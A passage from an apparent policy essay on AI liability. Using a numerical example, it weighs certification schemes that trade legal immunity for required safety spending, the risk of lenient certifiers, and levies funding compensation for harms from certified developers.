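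This is much better for the public than selling immunity for a flat payment. In the running example, liability costs the firm $68 million, including its safety spending. If a certifier required $40 million of safety work and removed the liability, the firm would save $28 million by joining and would take more care than it does now. It would even accept a requirement of $60 million. Developers value protection from lawsuits, so a government can require a lot of safety work in return.

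The result depends on how strict the certifier is. Ball wants several private certifiers to compete on cost and technical standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. But a developer has an obvious reason to prefer a certifier that accepts $10 million of paperwork over one that requires $40 million of work. If the government failed to shut down the lenient certifier, the developer would stop its safety work, and the chance of an incident would rise from 6% to 10%.

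Certification also covers only the dangers the certifier thought to ask about. A developer that can still be sued has an incentive to fix a danger its engineers have just discovered, even if no standard mentions it. Certification removes that incentive for dangers involving misuse, including the cyberattacks and biological attacks that many resilience funds would prepare for. A legislature could keep some of the incentive by withdrawing the protection from developers that hid a known danger, as the oil spill law removes the cap after gross negligence.

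Certified developers would still cause some harm. The firm has a 4% chance of a $2,000 million incident when it spends $40 million on safety, and the victims could sue only the attacker. A resilience fund could compensate them, and a levy could charge certified developers for the remaining $80 million of expected harm. The firm's total cost would then be $120 million, compared with $68 million under the present rules, so it would stay out of a voluntary scheme. The government would have to make certification compulsory, or accept a smaller levy and leave taxpayers or victims to bear the rest of the cost.
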